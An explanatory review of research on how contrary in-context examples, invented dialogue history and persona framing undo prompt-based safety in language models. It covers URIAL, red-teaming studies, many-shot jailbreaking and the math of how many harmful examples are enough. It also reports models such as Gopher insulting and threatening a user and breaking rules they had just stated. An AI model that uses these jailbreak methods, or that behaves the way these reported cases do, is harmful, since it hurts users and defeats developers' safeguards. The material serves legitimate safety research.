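# How adversarial examples and document framing undo safety behavior set up in a prompt

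## Making a base model behave safely with text alone

A large language model is a program that takes a text prompt and computes how probable each next token is (a token is a word or a fragment of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until it has a reply. Developers can make the model act as a careful assistant in two ways. They can train it further, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Or they can leave the weights alone and put instructions, sample exchanges, or both before the user's request. This added text is called a safety prompt. It takes little effort to write, but the user's text goes into the same prompt. Since 2021, researchers have studied how easily a few contrary examples, or a prompt laid out as some other kind of document, undo a safety prompt's effect, and whether more safe examples restore it.

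### Base models, chat models and in-context learning

A base model has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In such text, an answer often follows a question, but so do more questions, as on an exam. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that a base model given only a question may repeat it, invent further questions, add background, or give an answer that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

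A chat model is a base model with further training, usually in two steps. Developers first train it on requests paired with good answers. They then adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model of people's preferences scores its replies. Most of a chat model's refusals come from this further training, though researchers have found base models that refuse some harmful requests without a safety prompt.

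Lin and colleagues measured how much the training that follows pretraining changes a model. They took replies to 1,000 requests from Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, and checked how the base version ranked each token the chat model chose. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, including words that open a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the two models differed most near the start of a reply. These figures somewhat overstate how similar the models are, because at every position the base model continues a reply that the chat model has already begun. Still, if refusing depends on a few early tokens, text that changes those tokens may be enough to produce or prevent a refusal.

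The usual method is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from the prompt without any change to its weights. A developer joins *k* requests *x* and their replies *y* into one string, *x*₁*y*₁*x*₂*y*₂…*x*ₖ*y*ₖ, and adds a new request at the end. The text the model writes next is its reply. Each pair is called an example, or shot. After three questions answered in French, a capable base model will probably answer the fourth in French.

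### URIAL, a safety prompt of 1,011 tokens

Lin and colleagues built URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment) on this principle. It is a fixed text of about 670 words placed before every request. It opens with general instructions, called the system text, which they adapted from the one for Llama-2-chat. The system text introduces a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant and names the headings that mark queries and answers. It then calls for helpful, honest and well-structured answers, forbids harmful, unethical or illegal content even where that might help the user, and allows the assistant to decline controversial topics.

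Three examples follow, always the same ones in the same order:

- A user asks how to hurt a friend who stole money. The reply sympathizes, declines, and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft.
- A user plays a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The reply lists six techniques and warns against coercion.
- A user asks about common types of renewable energy, and the reply describes five.

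Only the example about the friend contains a refusal. "Restyled" means that the answers typically open with a greeting, use a numbered list where one fits, and end on a friendly note. The user's request comes after the last example, under the same heading as the earlier queries, and the model fills in the answer.

Lin and colleagues tested safety by giving each model 200 hostile or malicious requests and having ChatGPT rate the replies from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe).

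| Base model | Question template only | URIAL, 3 examples | URIAL, 8 examples | Chat version, no URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70b | 1.50 | 4.96 | not reported | 5.00 |

Ordinary examples, without the restyling or the system text, raised Llama-2-7b's score only to 1.97. Llama-2-70b scored 4.88 with a version of URIAL that had a single example, about renewable energy, even though the prompt contained no refusal for the model to copy. For a large model, then, the instructions and one polite answer were enough to produce nearly all of the safe behavior.

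Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, tested which part of the prompt mattered most. They ran Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 100 safety requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. URIAL's examples without the system text or special headings gave safety scores of 4.17, 4.70 and 4.99, respectively. The system text and headings without examples gave 3.19, 3.78 and 4.43. The examples led to safer responses than the written rules did, most clearly in the smaller models, which makes examples an obvious tool for anyone who wants to make a model behave unsafely.

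URIAL's assistant is weaker than these safety scores might suggest. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) retested it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored up to 10. Llama-3-70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL, against 8.74 for its chat version, and the base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50, against 8.99. Scores were lower on the second turn, where base GPT-4 averaged 5.04. Part of URIAL's success also came from the settings used to pick tokens. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, against 7.00 with the full prompt. These results don't overturn the safety ratings, because MT-Bench measures helpfulness.

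One of Zhao and colleagues' side experiments is more directly relevant to attacks. They kept URIAL's three questions but paired them with answers to unrelated kinds of request. Mistral-7B-v0.2's first-turn score was 6.52 with no examples, 6.99 with the correct answers and 4.13 with the mismatched ones, so the bad examples lowered the score about five times as much as the good ones raised it.

### Who writes which part of the prompt

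Suppose a developer runs a gardening help line on a base model and wants polite replies. The developer's part of the prompt comes first and contains a sentence asking for courtesy, followed by three gardening questions with courteous answers. The user's part comes next, say a question about yellowing tomato leaves, and the model continues from there. Now suppose someone wants the model to insult people who ask about tomatoes. In this example, a polite reply stands in for a safe one and an insulting reply for a harmful one. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used a similar substitution in a test called "opportunities to insult", which put innocent questions to a model and recorded whether it insulted the person asking.

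In this layout the user's text comes last, just before the reply. The headings that separate questions from answers are ordinary characters, so a user can type them too and write an invented exchange that looks exactly like the developer's examples. Chat services make this harder. Anil and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented dialogue history, so the plain form of their attack needed access through an API, the interface programmers use.

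What an attacker can do depends on who runs the model. Under *replacement*, the attacker has downloaded the weights and writes the whole prompt, replacing the request for courtesy and the polite examples with three insulting examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, giving open base models their own harmful examples and no safety prompt. Under *accumulation*, the developer runs the model and the attacker can only add text after the developer's. The three polite examples stay, and the attacker adds insulting ones after them before asking about tomatoes.

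Someone who holds the weights can do everything a customer of the help line can, including retyping the developer's prompt and adding to it, so an accumulation attack that works for the customer also works for the holder of the weights. But an attack that works without the developer's prompt may fail when the prompt is present. For example, three insulting examples may be enough when nothing opposes them, but do little after three polite ones and an instruction. Similarly, a safety prompt that withstands everything users add does not protect against a person who deletes it. Chat models complicate the comparison because their trained refusals remain in the weights after the prompt is gone.

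*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which requests the attacker might make, and under what conditions the attacker works. If two rates estimate different quantities, we learn little about which system is safer by comparing them, just as we learn little by comparing a two-year survival rate under one drug with a three-year rate under another. Replacement and accumulation differ in the attacker's conditions, so a higher rate under replacement would not show that the model was weaker.

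### Attack success rate and its judges

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, according to some judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it for *n* requests with up to *K* attempts at each:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\}$$

Here *q*ᵢ is a request, *y*ᵢₜ is the model's reply on attempt *t*, and *J* is the judge, which returns 1 for success. If the model answers 10 of 50 gardening questions with an insult, the rate is 20%.

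Repeated attempts make a success more likely. If each independent attempt has a fixed chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so a 1% chance grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, without using any attack. Every request succeeded at least once according to one judge, and half did according to another.

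The more lenient judge was keyword matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. This can greatly overstate the success rate. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, keyword matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were gave 2.7%. They read 50 replies from one of the three target models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

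Measured success rates for attacks by example depend just as much on the choice of judge. Nguyen and colleagues placed twenty harmful examples before each request to Vicuna-7B, a chat model from 2023. The success rate was 40% by keyword matching, up from 30% with no attack, and 44% by the language-model judge, up from 24%. A trained classifier gave 4% in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to determine which judge was right, and they do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. False positives are the most obvious problem because, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out, they directly inflate the measured rate.

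Keyword matching is even less reliable for base models. A base model asked how to treat yellowing tomato leaves may produce five more gardening questions. Because that output contains no refusal phrase, a keyword judge would record a successful attack, even though the model neither refused nor answered. Wang and colleagues made this objection in 2024, noting that base models rarely reject a request but follow instructions too poorly to guarantee the user anything useful. They had GPT-4 rate replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5 on relevance, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and detail. With only a question template, Llama-2-7b scored 3.93 for relevance but 2.01 for depth and 2.18 for detail. Averaging the five ratings can still make refusals look risky, because a good refusal is rated highly for clarity and accuracy. This inflates the average risk scores of models under URIAL.

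Safety ratings can also be too high when a model's output is incoherent. The Llama 2 base models that Huang and colleagues tested scored between 2.12 and 2.28 for safety when given only the request. Adding headings for question and answer lowered the safety scores to between 1.47 and 1.74, while helpfulness rose at every size. The headings probably got the models to answer, when their earlier output had been too incoherent to do harm. Short outputs don't always score well, though. With the system text alone, the 70-billion-parameter model's outputs averaged a length of 8, against 94 or more in its other configurations, and it scored 1.55 for safety. A judge for base models needs at least three verdicts: refused, answered harmfully, and did neither.

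### Negative log-likelihood

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) avoids the judge by skipping the sampled reply altogether. The experimenter fixes a harmful reply in advance and computes how probable the model finds it. For a request *q*\* with the chosen reply *a*\*, after *n* examples, Anil and colleagues average this quantity over many draws:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\log P(a^* \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n, q^*)$$

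A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) means a more likely reply. The measure is useful when success is rare. For example, a few insulting examples might raise the probability of one particular insult from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A tester who samples 100 replies before and after would almost certainly not see that insult and would report 0% both times, but the NLL would fall from 13.8 to 9.2 (using natural logarithms).

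However, NLL measures the probability of only one wording, and a model might insult the gardener in many others. In most of their experiments, Anil and colleagues also drew the test replies from the same source as the examples. If every sample insult opens with the same sneer, the next one becomes more likely partly because the model has picked up the phrasing, so a falling NLL reflects both willingness to insult and familiarity with the style. Computing NLL also requires the developer to reveal the model's probabilities, so Anil and colleagues had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of their comparison.

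## The first assistant prompts under hostile questioning, 2021–2022

Researchers were using prompts as a safety measure two years before URIAL. In December 2021, teams at Anthropic and DeepMind each described turning a large base model into an assistant by giving it a written conversation to continue. The prompts looked effective in early tests. They did much worse in the red-teaming studies both companies published in 2022, in which people or other language models attack a system to find its failures.

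### Two prompts from December 2021

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, or HHH. Their HHH prompt consists of 14 invented conversations between a human and an assistant and runs to 4,600 words, about seven times the length of URIAL. Two of the researchers wrote it before the team had built any tests, so they could not have tuned the prompt to the tests. The assistant in the conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate, but it is never shown refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. Models given the prompt often avoided harmful behavior anyway, much as Llama-2-70b later did with URIAL's single example about renewable energy.

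Askell and colleagues tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Roughly fifty concerned harmlessness. They scored an answer *a* to a question *q* by

$$I(a,q) = \log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

which measures how much more likely the question makes the answer. Dividing by *P*(*a*) keeps a stock phrase from scoring well just because it is common. The prompt raised the share of questions on which the better answer scored higher, and it helped larger models more. This held for harmlessness too.

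They also had each model write 25 continuations for each of 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. A separate program scored the continuations for toxicity. Without the prompt, toxicity rose steadily with model size. The prompt lowered it, and for toxic openings it did so more in larger models. But the prompted models received each opening inside an exchange in which the human asks for a non-toxic completion and the assistant agrees to write one, while the plain models received only the opening. Some of the improvement may come from that request.

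In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) used a much shorter prompt, about 480 words, for Gopher, DeepMind's base model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt introduces Gopher as a "respectful, polite and inclusive" assistant and continues with 13 exchanges. None of them includes a dangerous request, but in one the assistant declines to give a political opinion, and in another it tells a user with a tingling leg to ask a doctor.

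Rae and colleagues found a similar pattern in toxicity. Without the prompt, larger models responded to toxic text with more toxic text, but with it, toxicity tended to fall slightly as models grew, except after the most toxic inputs. They also trained a version of Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue, and in 1,400 comparisons raters showed no preference between its replies and the original's. However, both versions were given the prompt, so the result suggests only that this training added little to the prompt's effect. The comparison didn't test the trained version without the prompt.

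### Context distillation

The HHH prompt took up most of the 8,192 tokens that Askell and colleagues' models could read at once, leaving about 1,500 for everything else. Training a model on the prompt's text would free that space, but it would not have the same effect as prompting the model with it. For example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will continue with 64. A model trained on that list learns that lists of numbers are common and may count well once it gets going, but nothing leads it to start at 64.

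Askell and colleagues' solution, context distillation, trains a model without the prompt to make the same predictions as a model with it. The quantity to minimize is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here *C* is the prompt, *X* is other text, *p*₀ is the original model and *p*θ is the model in training. *D*KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. For example, if a courteous prompt raises the probability of a polite opening word from 20% to 80%, training moves the model's probability without the prompt from 20% toward 80%.

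The researchers put the HHH prompt before a mixture of ordinary training text and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model on each passage and stored its 50 most probable next tokens at every position, with their probabilities. They then trained models of every size to reproduce these predictions without the prompt. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, including toxicity. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted version about 54% of the time.

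A distilled model is no longer strictly a base model, though its extra training only imitates the effect of a prompt. Someone who downloads the weights cannot remove the distilled prompt by deleting text. A user can still add contrary examples, and the prompt no longer contains 14 polite conversations to counter them. Askell and colleagues did not test whether a distilled prompt withstands such examples better or worse than a written one.

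### Gopher's prompt against half a million questions

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested the prompted Gopher with questions written by another copy of Gopher. The second copy generated them by continuing a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The prompted Gopher answered each question, and a smaller model trained on human labels classified each answer as offensive or not. The attacker could add text after DeepMind's prompt but could not replace the prompt.

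The half-million questions from the plain list drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Perez and colleagues then made the questions harder. They put earlier questions into the questioner's prompt, favoring those that had drawn offensive replies, or trained the questioner on the successful ones. They also trained it by reinforcement learning, penalizing it for straying too far from its original way of writing. For comparison, they used questions paid workers had written to provoke other chatbots.

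| Source of the questions | Offensive questions | Offensive replies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| List with five earlier questions | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Training on successful questions | 9.0% | 8.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.5% | 13.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 18.9% | 42.3% |
| Paid people | 35.6% | 11.7% |

These rates are not comparable with the attack success rates of later studies, because those studies start from harmful requests and most of the questions here were innocent. The 42.3% rate mostly reflects one line of questioning, since 78% of the questions in that set contained the word "invisible", as in asking what Gopher would do if nobody could see it. The lowest rates are uncertain because the classifier agreed with human labels 84.5% of the time on a separate set of conversations, so false alarms could account for much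 of the 3.7%.

In some replies, the model mentioned the prompt's rules before breaking them. In one, Gopher wrote that its creators had told it to avoid political opinions, and then gave its opinion of a businessman. It had evidently picked up the instruction, but a text can also plausibly continue with a character stating a rule and then ignoring it. Perez and colleagues suggested adding examples to the prompt in which the assistant rejects a premise or declines to answer, but they did not try this.

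### Drift within a conversation

Perez and colleagues also had the two models talk to each other for up to eight turns each, generating 4,000 conversations in each of four set-ups. In three set-ups the questioner was adversarial, and in two of those it was told to provoke Gopher subtly, without being too toxic itself. In the fourth, it played the friendly user from Gopher's own prompt. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the adversarial conversations went on. In all four set-ups, Gopher's next reply was more likely to be offensive the longer its current run of offensive replies, from one to seven.

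In-context learning offers an explanation. When the user sends message *n*, the model receives the string

$$C\,x_1y_1x_2y_2\ldots x_{n-1}y_{n-1}x_n$$

where *C* is the developer's prompt, each *x* is a user's message and each *y* is a reply the model has already given. Apart from *C*, this is the same layout that a developer uses to teach by example. If the gardening help line's model insults a user once, that exchange sits in the prompt as an example of an insulting reply, closer to the next question than any of the polite ones. The user does not have to invent anything. A chat service that prevents users from inserting made-up replies therefore leaves this route open, provided that the user can get a first bad reply.

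The counts alone do not prove that earlier offensive replies caused later ones. Suppose half of all questioners are provocative and get an offensive reply 40% of the time, while the others get one 2% of the time, regardless of what came before. The overall rate is 21%. After one offensive reply, there is a 95% chance that the questioner is provocative, so the chance of a second is 38%, nearly double the overall rate, even though the first reply had no influence. Perez and colleagues' figures imply that Gopher replied offensively to about 24% of the offensive questions written by paid people and 5% of their other questions, which suggests that such differences were real. The questioner also read the whole conversation, so a rude reply could have made its next message ruder.

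One of the published conversations is harder to explain by hostile questioning. A student remarks that a test was easy, and Gopher calls the student dumb. It keeps insulting them and threatens to report them to the dean, though the classifier marks none of the student's messages as offensive. This is a single, selected case. To test whether Gopher's own insults lead to more, an experiment would keep the user's messages fixed, replace the insults with polite replies, and check whether Gopher's next reply changed. Perez and colleagues did not run this experiment, but their advice to end offensive conversations as early as possible makes sense whether the user's questions or Gopher's earlier insults are responsible, since an early insult is at least a warning sign.

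### Crowdworkers against four kinds of model

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, put Anthropic's assistants in front of 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get them to say something bad. The workers held open-ended conversations, usually of one to four turns, without knowing which model they had. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful. There were four kinds of model, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

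- The plain model was a base model with one sample conversation, which it needed in order to behave like a chat partner at all.
- The prompted model had the HHH prompt. Ganguli and colleagues also used context-distilled versions.
- The filtered model wrote 16 replies with the prompted model, and a preference model, trained on the workers' choices, selected the two least harmful.
- The RLHF model started from the prompted model and received further training by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the preference model's scores as the reward.

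Only the RLHF model was a chat model in the usual sense. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The preference model also scored every reply for harmlessness, and Ganguli and colleagues kept the worst score in each conversation.

The workers' ratings showed no discernible difference between the plain and the prompted models. The harmlessness scores also differed little, and at 52 billion parameters the plain model was rated less harmful than the prompted one. Neither kind became clearly easier or harder to attack as model size increased. These findings contradicted the earlier toxicity results, and Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the fixed sentence openings used in those tests may be less adversarial than a person who keeps trying. URIAL's high safety ratings also came from fixed requests, so the same doubt applies to them.

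The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the safety prompt. The plain model already had one example of an assistant conversation, so the experiment measured the effect of replacing that conversation with 14, none of which contained a refusal. Askell and colleagues had seen only a small effect from a similar change. With the largest model, people judging helpfulness and honesty preferred the full prompt to a one-conversation version about 53% of the time. The success ratings were also noisy. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with the original workers was only 0.32 (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect), or 0.49 when they sorted attacks into just successes and failures.

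The filtered models were the hardest to attack, both by the workers' ratings and by the harmlessness score, though often because they were evasive. By the harmlessness score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest matched the filtered model. But they had been trained to raise that score, and the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes how Anthropic made these models, reports that versions trained only to be helpful were far easier to attack than versions trained to be both helpful and harmless. In informal tests outside the main dataset, however, Ganguli and colleagues got offensive output even from the RLHF model trained to be both, by asking it to play a malevolent character.

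In both red-teaming studies, the number of harmful replies in the prompt depended on how the conversation went. Perez and colleagues could count up to seven in a row, but only in conversations that had already gone badly, and Ganguli and colleagues gave each conversation a single score. To measure the effect of contrary examples, an experimenter has to choose their number and keep the final request the same. Large numbers of examples would not have fitted anyway, because the full HHH prompt left only 1,500 tokens, enough for about 15 exchanges of 100 tokens each.

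## Why contrary examples can outweigh a safety prompt, 2021–2023

Web text comes from physicists, novelists, trolls and customer-service staff, usually without a label saying which. To predict it well, a language model has to infer from the words so far what kind of text it is continuing. Between 2021 and 2023, several researchers used this to explain why a few examples can change a model's behavior so much. On their account, a prompt is evidence about its source. The reply depends on how strongly the safety prompt suggests a careful assistant compared with how strongly the harmful examples suggest a harmful writer.

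### In-context learning as inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why in-context learning works when prompts made of examples look so unlike ordinary documents. One of their prompts states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". A typical biography follows a person's nationality with their occupation, not with somebody else's name, yet the base model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

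Their explanation is that documents hang together. A biography remains a biography from one sentence to the next, so a model that predicts it well must infer early on what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the concept. Given a prompt, the model in effect averages its predictions over every concept that might lie behind it:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

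The last factor is the concept's share of the average. By Bayes' rule, this share depends on how common the concept was in training and how well it predicts the prompt. Each new example multiplies in the probability that the concept gives it, so concepts that predict the examples badly soon lose their share.

To prove that this works, Xie and colleagues assumed that each concept is a hidden Markov model, a simple text generator that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each. They also assumed that the trained model matches its training text exactly. The odd jumps between examples can mislead the inference, so their theorem requires each example to carry more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. If it does, the model's top prediction becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows. Longer examples help because both the questions and the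 answers carry information about the concept.

One possible explanation of in-context learning is that examples in a prompt select among kinds of text that the model can already produce. Researchers tested this idea on 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens in all, generated from five concepts. Small models trained on these documents learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept or when the prompts came from concepts that the training text didn't contain. This explanation is not very reassuring for safety, because the web text used to train language models contains many insults and more harmful material.

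### A theorem about rare behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, applied the same reasoning to harmful behavior. They divide a model's possible sources into two groups and write its probabilities for text as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Here *P*₋ is the ill-behaved source, *P*₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the ill-behaved source's share before any prompt. A prompt *s* changes the shares according to

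$$\frac{\text{share of }P_-}{\text{share of }P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

Suppose α, the initial probability of the ill-behaved source, is one in a million, and that source is 100 times as likely as the well-behaved one to produce each sentence of a user's prompt. After three sentences the two sources are about equally likely, and after four the ill-behaved one has a probability of about 99%.

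The theorem makes this precise. Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness. They assume that the ill-behaved source averages no better than some negative score γ, whatever text comes before. They also assume that the two sources stay distinguishable: in text drawn from the ill-behaved source, each new sentence favors that source by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under the two sources. Then some prompt of the following length, in sentences, brings the model's average score below γ + ε:

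$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The attacker can get such a prompt by sampling text from the ill-behaved source. Safety training can make α very small, but the required prompt length depends on α only through its logarithm, so making α a thousand times smaller adds 6.9/β sentences. A limit on prompt length could stop the attack, but without one, only α = 0 would rule it out.

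A rougher version of the result follows from the mixture alone. Since *P*(*s*) is at least α*P*₋(*s*), every text satisfies

$$-\log P(s) \le -\log P_-(s) + \log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The model's negative log-likelihood on a text is therefore at most log(1/α) higher than the ill-behaved source's, however long the text is. For α = 0.01, this limit is 4.6, or less than 0.05 per reply over 100 replies. On a long enough text from the ill-behaved source, the model must predict almost as that source would. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a later error bound of the same form, log(*N*)/τ, for a mixture of *N* sources and a context of length τ.

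Under some further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that a safety prompt only lengthens the harmful text an attacker needs, by an amount roughly proportional to the safety prompt's own length. In a conversation, the model's own good replies also count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so the user has to write enough to outweigh them too. Perez and colleagues saw the reverse in Gopher, where bad replies tended to precede more bad replies. Generating several replies and keeping the best one helps even less than a safety prompt. Choosing the best of 16 adds log 16, or about 2.8, divided by β to the attacker's prompt.

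In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues state the result for any behavior with a finite probability of appearing, but their theorem covers fewer cases. Two gardening help lines could use models that each insult 1% of first-time callers. The first model is a mixture in which 1% of conversations come from a source that always insults. The second insults at random 1% of the time, regardless of what came before. Insulting examples would make the first model insult almost everyone but would not affect the second, because it contains no source that stays insulting. Web text is surely closer to the first case, since rude writers tend to stay rude. Still, both models would have a 1% insult rate on a test with single requests, so a low attack success rate on such a test is weak evidence of how many examples it would take to raise it.

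Wolf and colleagues needed an ill-behaved source for their experiments, but nobody knows how to extract one from a real model, so they built a substitute by training Llama 2 13B chat on statements that express a bad trait, such as disagreeableness. They then gave the original chat model sentences sampled from the substitute. After about three sentences, the chat model's predictions had largely converged on the substitute's. A default safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Their estimates of log(1/α) for models in this family ranged from 18 to 30, which corresponds to an initial share between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. If those figures are roughly right, a few sentences were enough to bring out a behavior far too rare to show up in ordinary testing. The convergence is weaker evidence for hidden sources, because any model good at continuing text would come to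 match what it was given.

The base version of Llama 2 also converged on the ill-behaved text, but its estimated β was about five times smaller than the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training a model to refuse both lowers α and raises β. These changes could cancel out in the log(1/α)/β part of the required length. For example, if training cut α from one in a hundred to one in ten billion, log(1/α) would grow fivefold, and a fivefold increase in β would leave the ratio unchanged. They left the conjecture open, and their estimates depend on how well the substitute resembles a real component of each model.

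### Counting the examples

Wolf and colleagues measure prompts in sentences. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, adapted the argument to count examples. They write the model as

$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda)P_S$$

where *P*_H is a harmful source, *P*_S is a safe one, and λ is the harmful share. They make three assumptions:

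- Both sources are equally likely to produce any given request, so only the replies carry evidence.
- Each source's reply depends on the current request and on nothing earlier in the prompt.
- The harmful source's preferred reply is more than *e*^Δ times as likely under that source as under the safe one, and the same holds the other way round for the safe source's preferred reply.

Let ε be the tolerance, the largest acceptable gap between the model's expected harmfulness and the harmful source's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then *k* harmful examples are enough if

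$$k \ge \frac{\ln 2-\ln\lambda-\ln\epsilon}{\Delta}$$

For *k* safe examples to bring the model within ε of the safe source, the formula is the same with 1 − λ in place of λ.

This example uses Δ = 1, so each reply is about 2.7 times as likely under its own source, and ε = 0.05. A chat model might have λ = 0.01. The sum for harmful examples is then 0.69 + 4.61 + 3.00 = 8.30, so nine are enough. For safe examples it is 0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00 = 3.70, so four are enough. With λ = 0.5, which is closer to a model without safety training, five of either kind are enough.

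These counts are sufficient, but sometimes fewer examples are enough. If each example shifts the odds by exactly a factor of *e*, Bayes' rule gives the smallest number of examples that leaves the opposing source with a share of at most 5%.

| Harmful share λ | Harmful examples, formula | Harmful examples, Bayes' rule | Safe examples, formula | Safe examples, Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
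| 0.01 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 13 | 13 | 4 | 0 |

Wei and colleagues note that the formula requires fewer safe examples than harmful ones when λ is small, and they take this to match their experiments, in which they used only one or two safe examples to weaken attacks. But a model with a harmful share of 1% is already within 0.05 of the safe source without any added examples. The safe half of the theorem doesn't address resistance to attacks, because the prompt it describes contains no attack.

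The same assumptions do cover a prompt with both kinds of example. Since requests carry no evidence and replies don't depend on earlier text, the likelihood of the whole prompt breaks into one factor per reply. For *m* safe examples and *n* harmful ones, in logarithms,

$$\ln\frac{\text{share of }P_H}{\text{share of }P_S} = \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}+\sum_{i=1}^{m+n}\ln\frac{P_H(a_i\mid q_i)}{P_S(a_i\mid q_i)} \approx \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}+(n-m)\Delta$$

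The left side is the log-odds. Each harmful example raises it by about Δ, and each safe example lowers it by about Δ. The developer's written instructions would add their own term.

In the earlier gardening help line example, λ = 0.5 for insults and Δ = 1. The developer's three polite examples bring the insulting source's share down to 5%. If a user adds two insulting examples, the share rises to 27%. A third brings it to 50% and a sixth to 95%. A user who can delete the polite examples needs only three insulting ones to reach 95%. In this model, the attacker needs exactly one more harmful example for each safe example the developer includes. The developer has to fix the number of safe examples in advance, while the attacker can keep adding harmful ones until the prompt is full.

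### Sources that depend on earlier text

The least realistic of the three assumptions is that each source ignores earlier text. Insulting writers repeat their favorite insults, and Xie and colleagues' explanation depends on documents being coherent. The assumption is also unrealistic for the safe source. Transcripts from a polite help line rarely contain five insulting replies in a row, but after five, a sixth would hardly be surprising. The sixth insult is therefore weaker evidence against the polite source than the first one was.

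The harmful source could need far more examples if each one shifts the log-odds less than the last. Suppose the first harmful example shifts the log-odds by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3, and so on. If the harmful source starts with a share of λ = 0.01, it needs over 1,000 examples to reach 95%, compared with eight if every example shifts the log-odds by 1. If each shift is half the previous one, the total never exceeds 2, and the share stays below 7%.

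Weaker evidence doesn't make the model safe. The evidence weakens because the two sources now agree about the next reply, so the supposedly polite source predicts insults as well. The inequality derived earlier from the mixture still applies, since it doesn't require sources to ignore earlier text. On text typical of the harmful source, the model's total shortfall stays below ln(1/λ) whether the shares move or the sources converge. Without the assumption that sources ignore earlier text, the formula for *k* no longer holds and λ becomes a poor guide to behavior. The broader conclusion that enough harmful text leads to more of it still holds, provided the attacker's text resembles something the harmful source would write. A string of unrelated requests and replies may not meet that condition.

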